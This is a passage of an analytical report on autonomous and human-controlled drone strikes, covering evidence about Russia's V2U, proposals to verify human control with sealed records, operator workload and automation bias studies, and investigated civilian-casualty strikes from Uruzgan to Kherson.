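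Repeating the claim has made the evidence look stronger than it is. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, a machine-written database entry, calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* says that sending drones to hunt people inside a marked-off area "has already happened", though it soon adds "if accurate". Both rely on the New Scientist article, so there is still only one public witness, and he described deaths that someone else had inferred.

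The test seems to have been unusual. CSIS found that the Ukrainian systems it studied typically did not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging targets on their own. One academic who spoke to New Scientist thought the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better. That is possible, but secrecy or official restrictions could equally explain why no further tests have come to light.

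### Russia's V2U

There is more physical evidence about the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", began reporting on it in May 2025. He described 30 to 50 flights a day over three parts of the front, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. Ukraine's military intelligence service published findings from captured V2Us that June. It said they could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", as quoted in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

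CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* gives the most detailed account of how the drone changed. V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, which could have connected them to an operator. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. They had a computer powerful enough to run image recognition, and CSIS reports that the V2U uses YOLOv5, a widely available program that finds objects in pictures.

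A missing modem is strong evidence that nobody could redirect the drone or call it off after launch. It doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, because a simple cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without receiving commands. But a weapon that has a camera and trained recognition software, and no receiver, probably uses that software to find something to attack. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat.

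The best-described attack on civilians, however, happened when V2Us still carried modems. CSIS reports that in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) refers to people injured in a drone attack on a market, which may be the same incident.

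The V2Us in the May attack may have had modems like those recovered in June and July, in which case an operator could have spotted the crowd and ordered the attack. An observer on the ground can't see a mission plan, so someone must have recovered the plan from a drone or inferred from the flight path that the drones had departed from it. Software can also make drones circle and attack together even when a person has picked the target.

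These drones may not have coordinated with each other. CSIS suggests that they may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, since they can fly in formation without continuous radio contact, but it acknowledges that it inferred this from images.

Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian investigators, who have an interest in showing that Russian weapons are indiscriminate and that sanctions have failed to keep Western chips out of them. Still, an independent laboratory could check whether the modem is missing, though it could not check Kokhanovskyy's recollection. There is fairly strong evidence that Russia built a version of the V2U able to attack with no operator, but weaker evidence that this version, operating alone, selected and hit particular people.

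### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya attack in Zaporizhzhia, described earlier, killed people, and investigators found target templates in the drone's memory. It may therefore be the strongest public case of a deadly attack in which software chose the final target.

But the software was apparently looking for propane tanks, and it may never have detected the three people who died. A rule that banned autonomous weapons only against people might not cover this attack, because it was aimed at an object.

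Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, mentions that autonomous weapons may also have seen use in Ukraine in 2023, but gives no details.

### Why wreckage and video rarely settle the question

In most of these cases, the dispute is about how the drone's software was set at a particular moment. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told Vincent. People under attack can't see whether a pilot is watching them through the drone's camera. An absence of radio signals doesn't show that nobody is in control either, because a pilot can send commands through a fibre-optic cable instead.

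Video from the drone may not show whether an operator was in control. A box around a truck may mean that the pilot marked it, that software found it and the pilot approved the attack, or that the software attacked without the pilot's approval. The army that publishes the video can also cut out everything before the dive, including the moment when the pilot or software chose the target. A drone with no data link may never send any video back.

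Wreckage can show what a weapon was able to do, but often not what it did. UNIDIR warns that even examining the weapon's components won't always be conclusive. The explosion may destroy the memory, and Kallenborn notes that military drones may also have encryption or a self-destruct function. Investigators therefore learn most from drones that crashed or failed to explode, which may not be typical of those that worked.

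Some kinds of evidence are better than others:

| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A drone with no receiver | Nobody could command it after launch | It may have been flying to fixed coordinates |
| Recovered software | Whether it could search for targets itself | It may have several modes |
| The drone's own flight log | Which mode was on, and whether commands arrived | The explosion or encryption may make it unreadable |
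| Telemetry, the flight data a drone sends back | What the drone was doing until the link ended | It stops when the link does |
| The control station's command log | What the operator saw and ordered | The accused side holds it and could alter it |
| Behaviour during the attack | Reactions too fast, or drones too numerous, for human control | Programmed routes can produce similar behaviour |

Kallenborn argues that the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence against autonomy. This argument is reasonable for a weapon that has to recognise people in video, but weaker for one with an easier task. The Harpy, for example, was selecting radars as targets decades ago, before such chips existed.

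More broadly, he proposes looking for autonomous weapons by examining drones after attacks, rather than by searching factories, as inspectors do for equipment used to make nuclear weapons. Both sides in drone wars lose enormous numbers of drones, so there is plenty to examine. He wants governments and other organisations to fund research into drone forensics, and suggests combining its results with intercepted orders and public doctrine. This could expose a state that routinely used autonomous weapons, but it would be much less reliable for a single disputed strike in which one drone exploded and only its owner has the log.

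### Sealing the record of an attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed a way to make the owner's log trustworthy. They assume that nobody can prove in advance that a drone has no autonomous mode. Even if an army let inspectors read the software, it could install a different version the next day. They therefore suggest that states should be able to prove afterwards that a person controlled each attack.

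The control station would record the video and data on the operator's screen, the commands, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls. The record would also identify the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps through physical keys needed to operate the weapon. The state would keep this record itself.

A sealed device at the control station would then calculate a hash of the record, a short code derived from its contents. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open to inspection. It would store each hash with the time of the attack command, and an international organisation would collect the hashes during periodic visits.

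Suppose an operator orders an attack at 14:03:10 and the drone fires at 14:03:12. The state keeps the record, and the organisation later collects the record's hash and the time of the order. If someone alleges months afterwards that the drone acted alone, the organisation asks for the record and calculates the hash of the file the state hands over. If the two hashes match, the state has not changed the file since the attack; otherwise, it has handed over a different file.

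A second glass box on the drone would record when the weapon fired and store the code sent from the control station. A drone that fired at 14:03:08 could not have been responding to an order given at 14:03:10. The stored code would also show that the drone and the station had been in contact.

Loitering munitions and FPV drones are a problem because the second box blows up with the drone. Altmann suggests in his 2024 update that such a weapon should send its data to the control station just before the attack, so that both hashes are stored there. He acknowledges that someone still has to work out the rules for this.

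Jamming makes that harder. If the link fails after a pilot locks the drone onto a truck, the drone can't transmit its final data, and an attack on a target chosen by a person could look autonomous. The scheme would have to treat the pilot's lock as the attack command and send the codes at that moment. Investigators could then prove that a person had chosen the truck, but they would have to rely on software tests to know whether the drone had stayed on it.

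The proposal could help states that are telling the truth. If someone had sealed the control records for the Kargu-2s in Libya, the operators could have released them to support STM's denial. Gubrud and Altmann list refuting false allegations among the benefits for states that take part. Altmann adds that states could begin voluntarily, before any treaty, by giving their hashes to an intermediary they trust.

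### Would armies share such records?

The most obvious objection is that the records would help the enemy. Video from an operator's screen can reveal how well a camera works, where a unit was and how it searches for targets. Altmann agrees that live monitoring would be too intrusive, so he proposes that the organisation hold only hashes of the records at first. It would request a record once it no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps after some months but probably not much more than a year.

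A year may not be long enough, since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has lasted more than four and a camera or tactic from last year may still be in use. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details to the inquiry, which would help, but the record proves less as the state withholds more. Operators and commanders might also resist, because a record that proves human control also identifies the people involved and could become evidence against them if a strike killed civilians.

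A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the file since the device sealed it, but not that the recording was genuine to begin with. A state might still cheat by staging a recording in which an operator presses buttons that have no effect, or by using drones that it never registered. The second glass box makes staging harder, and wreckage from an unregistered drone would be suspicious. Altmann writes that researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically.

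In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed registering every remotely operated weapon and periodically inspecting its glass box. That might be feasible for a few hundred large drones, but Ukraine's forces now receive hundreds of thousands of fibre-optic drones a year. Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of the weapons, which is surely right for a Reaper but less clear for a cheap FPV drone that will fly once. Because armies reuse control stations, checking a random sample of the stations' records would be more practical than inspecting every drone.

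Altmann considers a lack of political will the main obstacle. In an arms race, a state that wants to keep the option of autonomous attack has little reason to install a device that could expose it. Governments have also used doubts about verification as an excuse to avoid arms control they opposed for other reasons. Altmann notes that the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but also recommended looking for technical ways to verify it.

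A genuine record would prove only that someone gave an order, not that the operator understood what was on the screen. But because it would include the screen and the time of each command, investigators could see how long the operator had to decide and whether the screen clearly showed a soldier or only a box around a blur.

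## Can an operator approve a strike without controlling it?

A sealed record can prove that a pilot ordered a strike, but a pilot handling several drones at once may have made less of the decision than the record suggests. Lasar's Group, a drone unit in Ukraine's National Guard, sends heavy bomber drones to targets 35 to 60 kilometres away. The flight takes more than 25 minutes each way, and Ukraine is short of soldiers, so giving each bomber its own pilot is wasteful. In 2026 the group was assigning up to five bombers to one pilot, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*.

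Software plans the routes. The pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes, aims the bombs, presumably orders their release, and moves on to the next, but no longer flies the aircraft to the target. It is less clear who picks the targets. A bomber that flies for 25 minutes to a particular place probably has a target before it takes off, so a commander or a reconnaissance crew may have chosen the target, leaving the pilot to check that it is still there.

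Lasar's Group doesn't seem to have given up much control. The pilot has a few minutes, far longer than an FPV pilot gets in the final dive, and the bombers attack one after another, so the pilot can concentrate on each. The arrangement would be more worrying if all five bombers arrived together, or if a commander decided that 20 seconds per strike was enough.

Ukraine also uses this division of labour for deliveries. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the operator switches between drones with one click, flying each by hand only in the last minutes. One battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. Hurrying is more dangerous on a bombing mission, where a pilot's mistake may kill the wrong people rather than drop a box in the wrong field.

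### What makes an approval nominal?

A person in the loop may be "ornamental rather than meaningful" (Bode, 2025, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*). An operator may have too little time to look at a target, too little information to judge it, or too many drones to follow. Even with enough time and information, an operator may approve a strike without properly checking it, because the software has been right every other time that day.

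Operators can easily overlook missing information, because even a sharp picture and a correct label may not show what a vehicle is being used for. Bode points out that decision-support software, which analyses data and recommends actions, tends to remove this kind of context.

The software may also have made the important choices before the operator sees anything. If it scans 500 vehicles and flags ten, the operator can reject any of the ten but may never learn why it did not flag the other 490, or whether an ambulance among them looks just like one of the flagged vans. Bode argues that focusing on the person at the end of the process distracts from these earlier stages, including how people prepared the data.

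### How many drones can one person handle?

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed a simple measure called fan-out, which estimates how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to attend to the robot.

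Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a drone can fly by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention. In those 60 seconds the operator can attend to four other drones, so one person can handle five. If each drone needs 45 seconds because the operator checks the target properly, the operator has time for only one other drone, so one person can handle two.

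If each of Lasar's Group's bombers needs no attention for 25 minutes and the strike takes five minutes, the formula gives a maximum of six bombers per operator, so five bombers is plausible. An FPV drone flown by hand needs constant attention, so its neglect time is close to zero and its fan-out is one.

An army that wants each operator to handle more drones can build drones that operate alone for longer, or it can reduce the time operators spend interacting with each drone. Better displays may reduce that time without harm, but telling operators to look less carefully also reduces it. The formula doesn't separate the two cases because it measures time, not the quality of decisions.

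*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military robot swarms, explains that giving one order to several drones also cuts the interaction time for each. If an operator spends 45 seconds on an order that sends nine drones to attack, the interaction time is five seconds per drone, but the operator has made only one judgement for all nine. With the same 60 seconds of neglect time, fan-out rises to 13.

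Ukraine already has software that works partly this way. With Styx, a system from the company Swarmer, the operator sets the mission and the target area. According to Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), the drones can then divide reconnaissance and strike roles among themselves and coordinate parts of the attack without a human command for each decision. Militarnyi describes combat use as still small in scale and discusses groups of three, eight or even 25 drones. If the operator approves only the mission and the area, this is more like launching a Harpy than carrying out five separate bombing runs. If the operator also confirms each target, it may be closer to what Lasar's Group does.

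### What the formula leaves out

The basic formula assumes that drones never need attention at the same time and that the operator always notices when one does. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that drones spend waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't realised that it needs help. In their version, waiting time goes into the denominator:

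Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The table uses 60 seconds of neglect time throughout and rounds down to whole drones.

| Time to check a target | Drones per operator, no waiting | Drones per operator, 15 seconds of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 13 | 4 |
| 15 seconds | 5 | 3 |
| 30 seconds | 3 | 2 |
| 45 seconds | 2 | 2 |

Waiting makes the most difference when the checks are short, so the arrangement that looks most efficient on paper is the most likely to fall short of expectations in practice.

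Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with 12 people, most of them military officers or officer trainees. Each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences. They did this in two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Three people worked with each of four levels of automation. The lowest level gave them a table of times and targets. The second turned the table into a coloured timeline, and the third added recommendations for avoiding busy periods. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

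A drone that needed help waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator finished with another one. When the operator failed to notice the problem, the average wait was 264 seconds. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a danger zone. Accounting for these waits reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67%.

The version with a veto had the smallest reduction, 36%. People using it had less to do but still failed to notice problems. This is a bad sign for "on the loop" supervision, because in a real attack, a 30-second window for a veto wouldn't help if the operator took four minutes to notice a problem. However, the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so the waiting times don't translate directly. With only three people at each level, the differences between levels are also uncertain.

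Later work suggests that the problem is general. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage at once, and found that both overestimated it. The overestimate was larger when operators misjudged what their robots could do.

Switching between drones also takes time. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of fleets of civilian inspection drones, allows a pilot five seconds to work out what is happening before taking over a drone, plus about 33 seconds of flying. Deciding whether people near a vehicle are soldiers could well take longer.

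Even the five-drone example is too optimistic, because in it the operator is busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the operator would have time for only three of the five drones. Olsen and Goodrich also warned that there is a limit to how many robots' situations a person can keep in mind at once.

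### Why operators trust a machine that is usually right

An operator with one drone and plenty of time may still approve a bad strike because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. This bias can lead people to follow bad advice or fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

It is partly rational for operators to approve the software's identifications without checking them carefully. Suppose the software correctly identifies 98 vehicles out of 100. An operator who approves everything will be wrong twice. Finding those two mistakes by checking each vehicle for 45 seconds would take 75 minutes, nearly all of it spent confirming that the software was right. After a few days of this, an operator may come to think that a quick glance is enough.

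*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. It surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to decide.

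In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received a recommendation, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers told them that the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomly varied these descriptions and whether the recommendation was right.

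People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong also changed their answers more often after AI advice (more than 25% of the time) than those with perfect practice scores (18%).

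Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right, so the results show how often participants followed the AI more than how often they were wrong to. When the survey described the adviser as well tested, participants changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary trust in a colleague, like that of a gun crew that fires at coordinates from a TB2.

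### Do soldiers make the same mistakes?

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

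| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to a drone operator because it covers only cases where the AI was wrong and adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores. It suggests that cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to make a mistake by following the AI, though they still did so in about one in 12 cases.

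Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Some of those who rejected it may have distrusted the AI, and others may have been confident in their first answers, but the experiment can't distinguish between these reasons.

The comparison also can't show that military training made the difference, because West Point selects its cadets and AI became much more familiar in the three years between the two surveys. Horowitz acknowledged in Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

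Automation bias may well be stronger in a real drone unit than in these experiments. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a drone operator may see the software's box before forming any opinion. The AI's advice was also wrong much more often than useful military software would be, and a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Bode adds that people defer to machines more under stress. But real operators may take more care over a decision to kill than participants did when no lives were at stake.

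### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The Patriot's software had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

Britain's Ministry of Defence concluded in its 2004 accident summary that the Tornado had probably not been sending the signal that identifies a friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

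A person was therefore in the loop when the Tornado's crew died, but human approval didn't prevent their deaths. It would be unfair to blame only the Patriot's operators, who believed a missile was coming towards them and had little other information. Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. An army that trains its operators to trust a machine is at least partly responsible for that trust.

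In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that such accidents come from a wider change in the operator's role. They catalogued automated features in 28 air-defence systems and examined four systems involved in failures that brought down civilian or military aircraft. They found that as software took over more tasks, operators went from active control to passive supervision and ended up with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". A Patriot operator may have almost nothing to do for hours, then have to work out within a minute whether the computer has made a rare mistake.

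Bode and Watts conclude that operators can exercise meaningful control only if they understand how the system works and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and can question the machine's choice of target. Operators should also be able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts believe that the routine use of air defences, which the armed forces of at least 89 countries have, has already lowered governments' standards for human control. They later feared that loitering munitions would do the same.

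The case studies can't show how often human supervision fails, because they were selected from systems that had already brought down the wrong aircraft. Air defence is also an unusually hard test of supervision, since a missile may arrive before anyone can examine it and waiting can get the crew killed. An operator whose drone is circling a parked truck usually has more time, so a quick approval is harder to justify.

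Distrusting the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

### Lavender and Maven: approval without a drone

Software that recommends targets to headquarters staff raises the same question, although it is not a drone. One example is Lavender, an Israeli system that helps identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call, quoting Israeli intelligence officers, reported that staff sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had flagged before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

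The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to check independently that each target met the legal definition and the army's own rules. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, write that the report's claim about checks lasting only seconds "was likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

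These accounts conflict about what the staff did, but commanders' rules could also explain a short check. If a commander decides that a certain level of confidence is enough, an analyst can follow the rules exactly and still add almost nothing to the decision. The commander would then have exercised most of the control before anyone knew who the target was.

Maven, an American system, uses image recognition and other data to help staff find targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in one US Army unit used it before 2026 to match the performance of a targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly took minutes to give senior commanders information that used to take hours or days.

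Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams can work at once and may have prepared some targets long before. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blamed the strike on old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the system, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so outsiders could not tell whether automation bias played a part. If the target database still listed the school as a military site, even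 a careful officer who checked only the database would have approved the strike.

### What makes approval more than a formality?

Training is the most obvious remedy, and the West Point results are encouraging, but no experiment described here randomly trained some operators and not others. A little training might even make operators defer more, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate knowledge of AI deferred to it most. However, they compared different people and didn't follow the same people as they learned. Ukraine's very short courses in terminal guidance may teach soldiers what the software does well without showing them enough of its failures.

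Training would probably be more useful if it included cases in which the software is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on case studies of Tesla cars, airliners and American air defences to make recommendations on design and working procedures as well as training. Bode and Watts also consider strict training necessary but "not a panacea", because some tasks are too fast or complex for even a well-trained person to supervise.

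Telling operators how thoroughly engineers have tested a system also seems to help. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when the survey described it as still in testing. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This can protect people in war only if the description is accurate for the conditions that day, because a system that engineers tested on tanks in open fields may not deserve the same trust on a city street.

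Interface design can help or hinder operators. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, people whose software recommended ways to avoid busy periods became preoccupied with perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. When plans changed often, their drones waited in the queue as long as those of people who had only a table. A plain timeline, which showed the same information as the table without recommending anything, worked better. The experiment was small, but it suggests that more advice doesn't always give operators more control.

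Another review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically and check the machine's output independently. Explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. For a drone operator, an independent check could mean looking at the unlabelled video before the software's box appears, or at a second drone's view of the same vehicle. Either check would add to the time spent on each drone, so the operator would have to handle fewer of them.

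Stopping people from trusting machines too much may not make them better at using correct advice, which the cadets rejected as often as civilians did. An operator must be willing to believe software when it correctly warns that a vehicle is a school bus.

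## Does direct human control prevent wrongful strikes?

Remedies for automation bias assume that people decide well once they have time, information and some doubt about the machine. Strikes in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2021 and in Ethiopia in 2022 are a harder test of that assumption, because people apparently made every important decision and civilians still died. All three strikes became known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often crews make such mistakes or how often they check again and decide not to fire.

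### Uruzgan: a crew that expected fighters

At dawn on 21 February 2010, two SUVs and a pickup truck drove through Uruzgan province in central Afghanistan. Intercepted messages suggested that insurgents were massing to attack US special forces and Afghan troops in the village of Khod. The American ground commander was seven miles from the convoy and couldn't see it, and relied on a Predator crew at an air base near Las Vegas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

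Video screeners in Florida and the crew of an AC-130 aircraft helped the Predator crew track the convoy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011). HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes how analysts typed their conclusions about the video and the screeners passed them by online chat to the Predator crew's intelligence coordinator. The soldiers on the ground then heard a version of these conclusions by radio. An observation could therefore go through several people before reaching the person who had to decide.

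At 6:15 the convoy stopped and 18 people got out, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. Some of them knelt to pray. The camera operator took this as proof that they were Taliban, saying "This is definitely it, this is their force" (quoted in Mother Jones' *What To Read This Morning*, 2011). Ordinary Afghan villagers also pray at dawn, so praying was not evidence that they were fighters.

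At 7:38 the pilot radioed the screeners' count of 21 "military age males", no women and two possible children. The soldiers asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. According to the transcript in Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011), the camera operator answered "Not toddlers" and the pilot added "early teens". Within a few seconds, these answers had turned a warning that might have stopped the attack into a description of people nearly old enough to fight.

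A Kiowa helicopter then fired missiles and rockets at the vehicles. The Predator only spotted the targets, as TB2s often did in Nagorno-Karabakh. The helicopter's crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women and children were present. By then the attack had killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The Los Angeles Times' later *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reports at least 15 dead.

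Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the US military, blamed the Predator crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting. He found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was harmless, and that two command posts had failed to analyse what the crew told them. The commander of NATO forces reprimanded four senior officers and admonished two junior ones.

McHale praised the ground commander for waiting several hours before attacking, but found that the crew and the command posts had wasted the time. The crew spent it collecting support for their first guess. Extra staff didn't solve the problem either. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory writes that the situation gained "interpretive momentum", and that the Florida unit had doubled up every position that morning. More people watched the video, but the camera's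 view was still narrow.

### Kabul: eight hours of watching the wrong man

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul. Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 Americans. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, but a military team in Qatar had watched him for eight hours and concluded that he was a threat.

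The strike killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians. Seven of the dead were children, the youngest aged two, according to a list from the campaign group Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC). For weeks the Pentagon maintained that the mission had succeeded despite the civilian deaths. On 17 September it called the strike a "tragic mistake", as Michigan Public (2021) reported.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people about the strike that killed 10 civilians in Afghanistan, including 22 who were directly involved, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. He attributed the deaths to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes. It resembles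 automation bias, except that people trust their own theory too much instead of a machine.

Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that video showed evidence of a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but the team missed it. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes Said telling reporters that he had "the luxury of time to review that data over weeks", whereas the team had only hours. The team's eight hours were still far more time than an FPV pilot or a Patriot crew gets.

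Said found no violation of the laws of war and recommended no disciplinary action, leaving that decision to commanders, according to The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*. A mistaken strike can still be lawful, because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to check a target, and they can do that and still be wrong. Whether this team did enough is hard for outsiders to judge because the Pentagon classified the full report, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Said was outside the strike planners' chain of command, but he was still an American officer reviewing an American strike. The Intercept (2021) concluded more harshly that the evidence behind fatal strikes is often "razor thin".

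### Dedebit: three bombs on a school

On the night of 7 January 2022, bombs hit a school compound in Dedebit, in Ethiopia's northern region of Tigray, where the government was fighting Tigrayan forces. People whom Amhara forces had driven out of western Tigray were sheltering there in classrooms and tents. Human Rights Watch (2022) counted at least 57 civilians killed and more than 42 wounded. The International Commission of Human Rights Experts on Ethiopia (2022), a United Nations inquiry, put the death toll at about 60.

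Nobody outside Ethiopia's armed forces has seen the crew's orders or video, so the sequence of events comes from survivors, photographs and satellite images. A few days before the attack, residents saw a drone circling over the town on market day. At about 11 p.m. on 7 January, a bomb went through the centre of the main school building's roof. No more than 30 seconds later, by one survivor's account, a second bomb hit people fleeing near the gate. A third landed in the compound after another minute.

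The evidence that an Ethiopian government drone carried out the strike is fairly strong. Fragments at the site came from the MAM-L, the Turkish laser-guided bomb that Azerbaijan's TB2s had carried. A light aircraft with a suitable laser can also drop this bomb, but witnesses recognised the sound of a drone, and only the government was using armed drones at the time. The peace organisation PAX had also identified a TB2 at an Ethiopian air base.

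Neither investigation found a military target. Human Rights Watch concluded that the repeated strikes "strongly suggest that the attack was deliberate". The UN experts found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, according to Garowe Online's *UN experts warn of potential for further atrocities amid resumption of conflict*. The BBC's *Tigray conflict* reported that Ethiopia's government denied targeting civilians. The government had not answered the UN experts' questions when they submitted their report.

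The bombs were laser-guided, so they probably landed where the crew aimed them. It is less certain what the crew believed about the compound. A commander could have told them it was a Tigrayan base, and people asleep under plastic sheets may have been hard to see from the air. The first two explosions were so close together that the crew may have released the second bomb before they saw anyone run.

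Still, this mistake would have been easy to avoid. Satellite images showed crowds in the compound in early December and dozens of tents by 1 January, so anyone who checked the site in daylight should have noticed that it was full of people. The third bomb is also harder to excuse than the second because the crew had more time to see what was happening.

### Kherson: pilots who could see their victims

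Better video would have helped in Uruzgan and perhaps in Kabul. Around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, Russian pilots had good enough video and used it to hunt civilians. Russian forces had withdrawn across the Dnipro river when Ukraine retook the city in November 2022. From July 2024, Russian drone units on the far bank systematically attacked people on the Ukrainian side, according to the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *They are hunting us* (2025). The Commission, another United Nations inquiry, interviewed 91 people from the area, examined more than 300 videos of attacks and worked out where 124 of them were filmed.

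News reports often describe these as FPV attacks. The Commission found that the pilots mostly used ordinary commercial drones, modified to drop explosives and return, and only occasionally drones that exploded on impact. Both kinds gave the pilot live video and close control.

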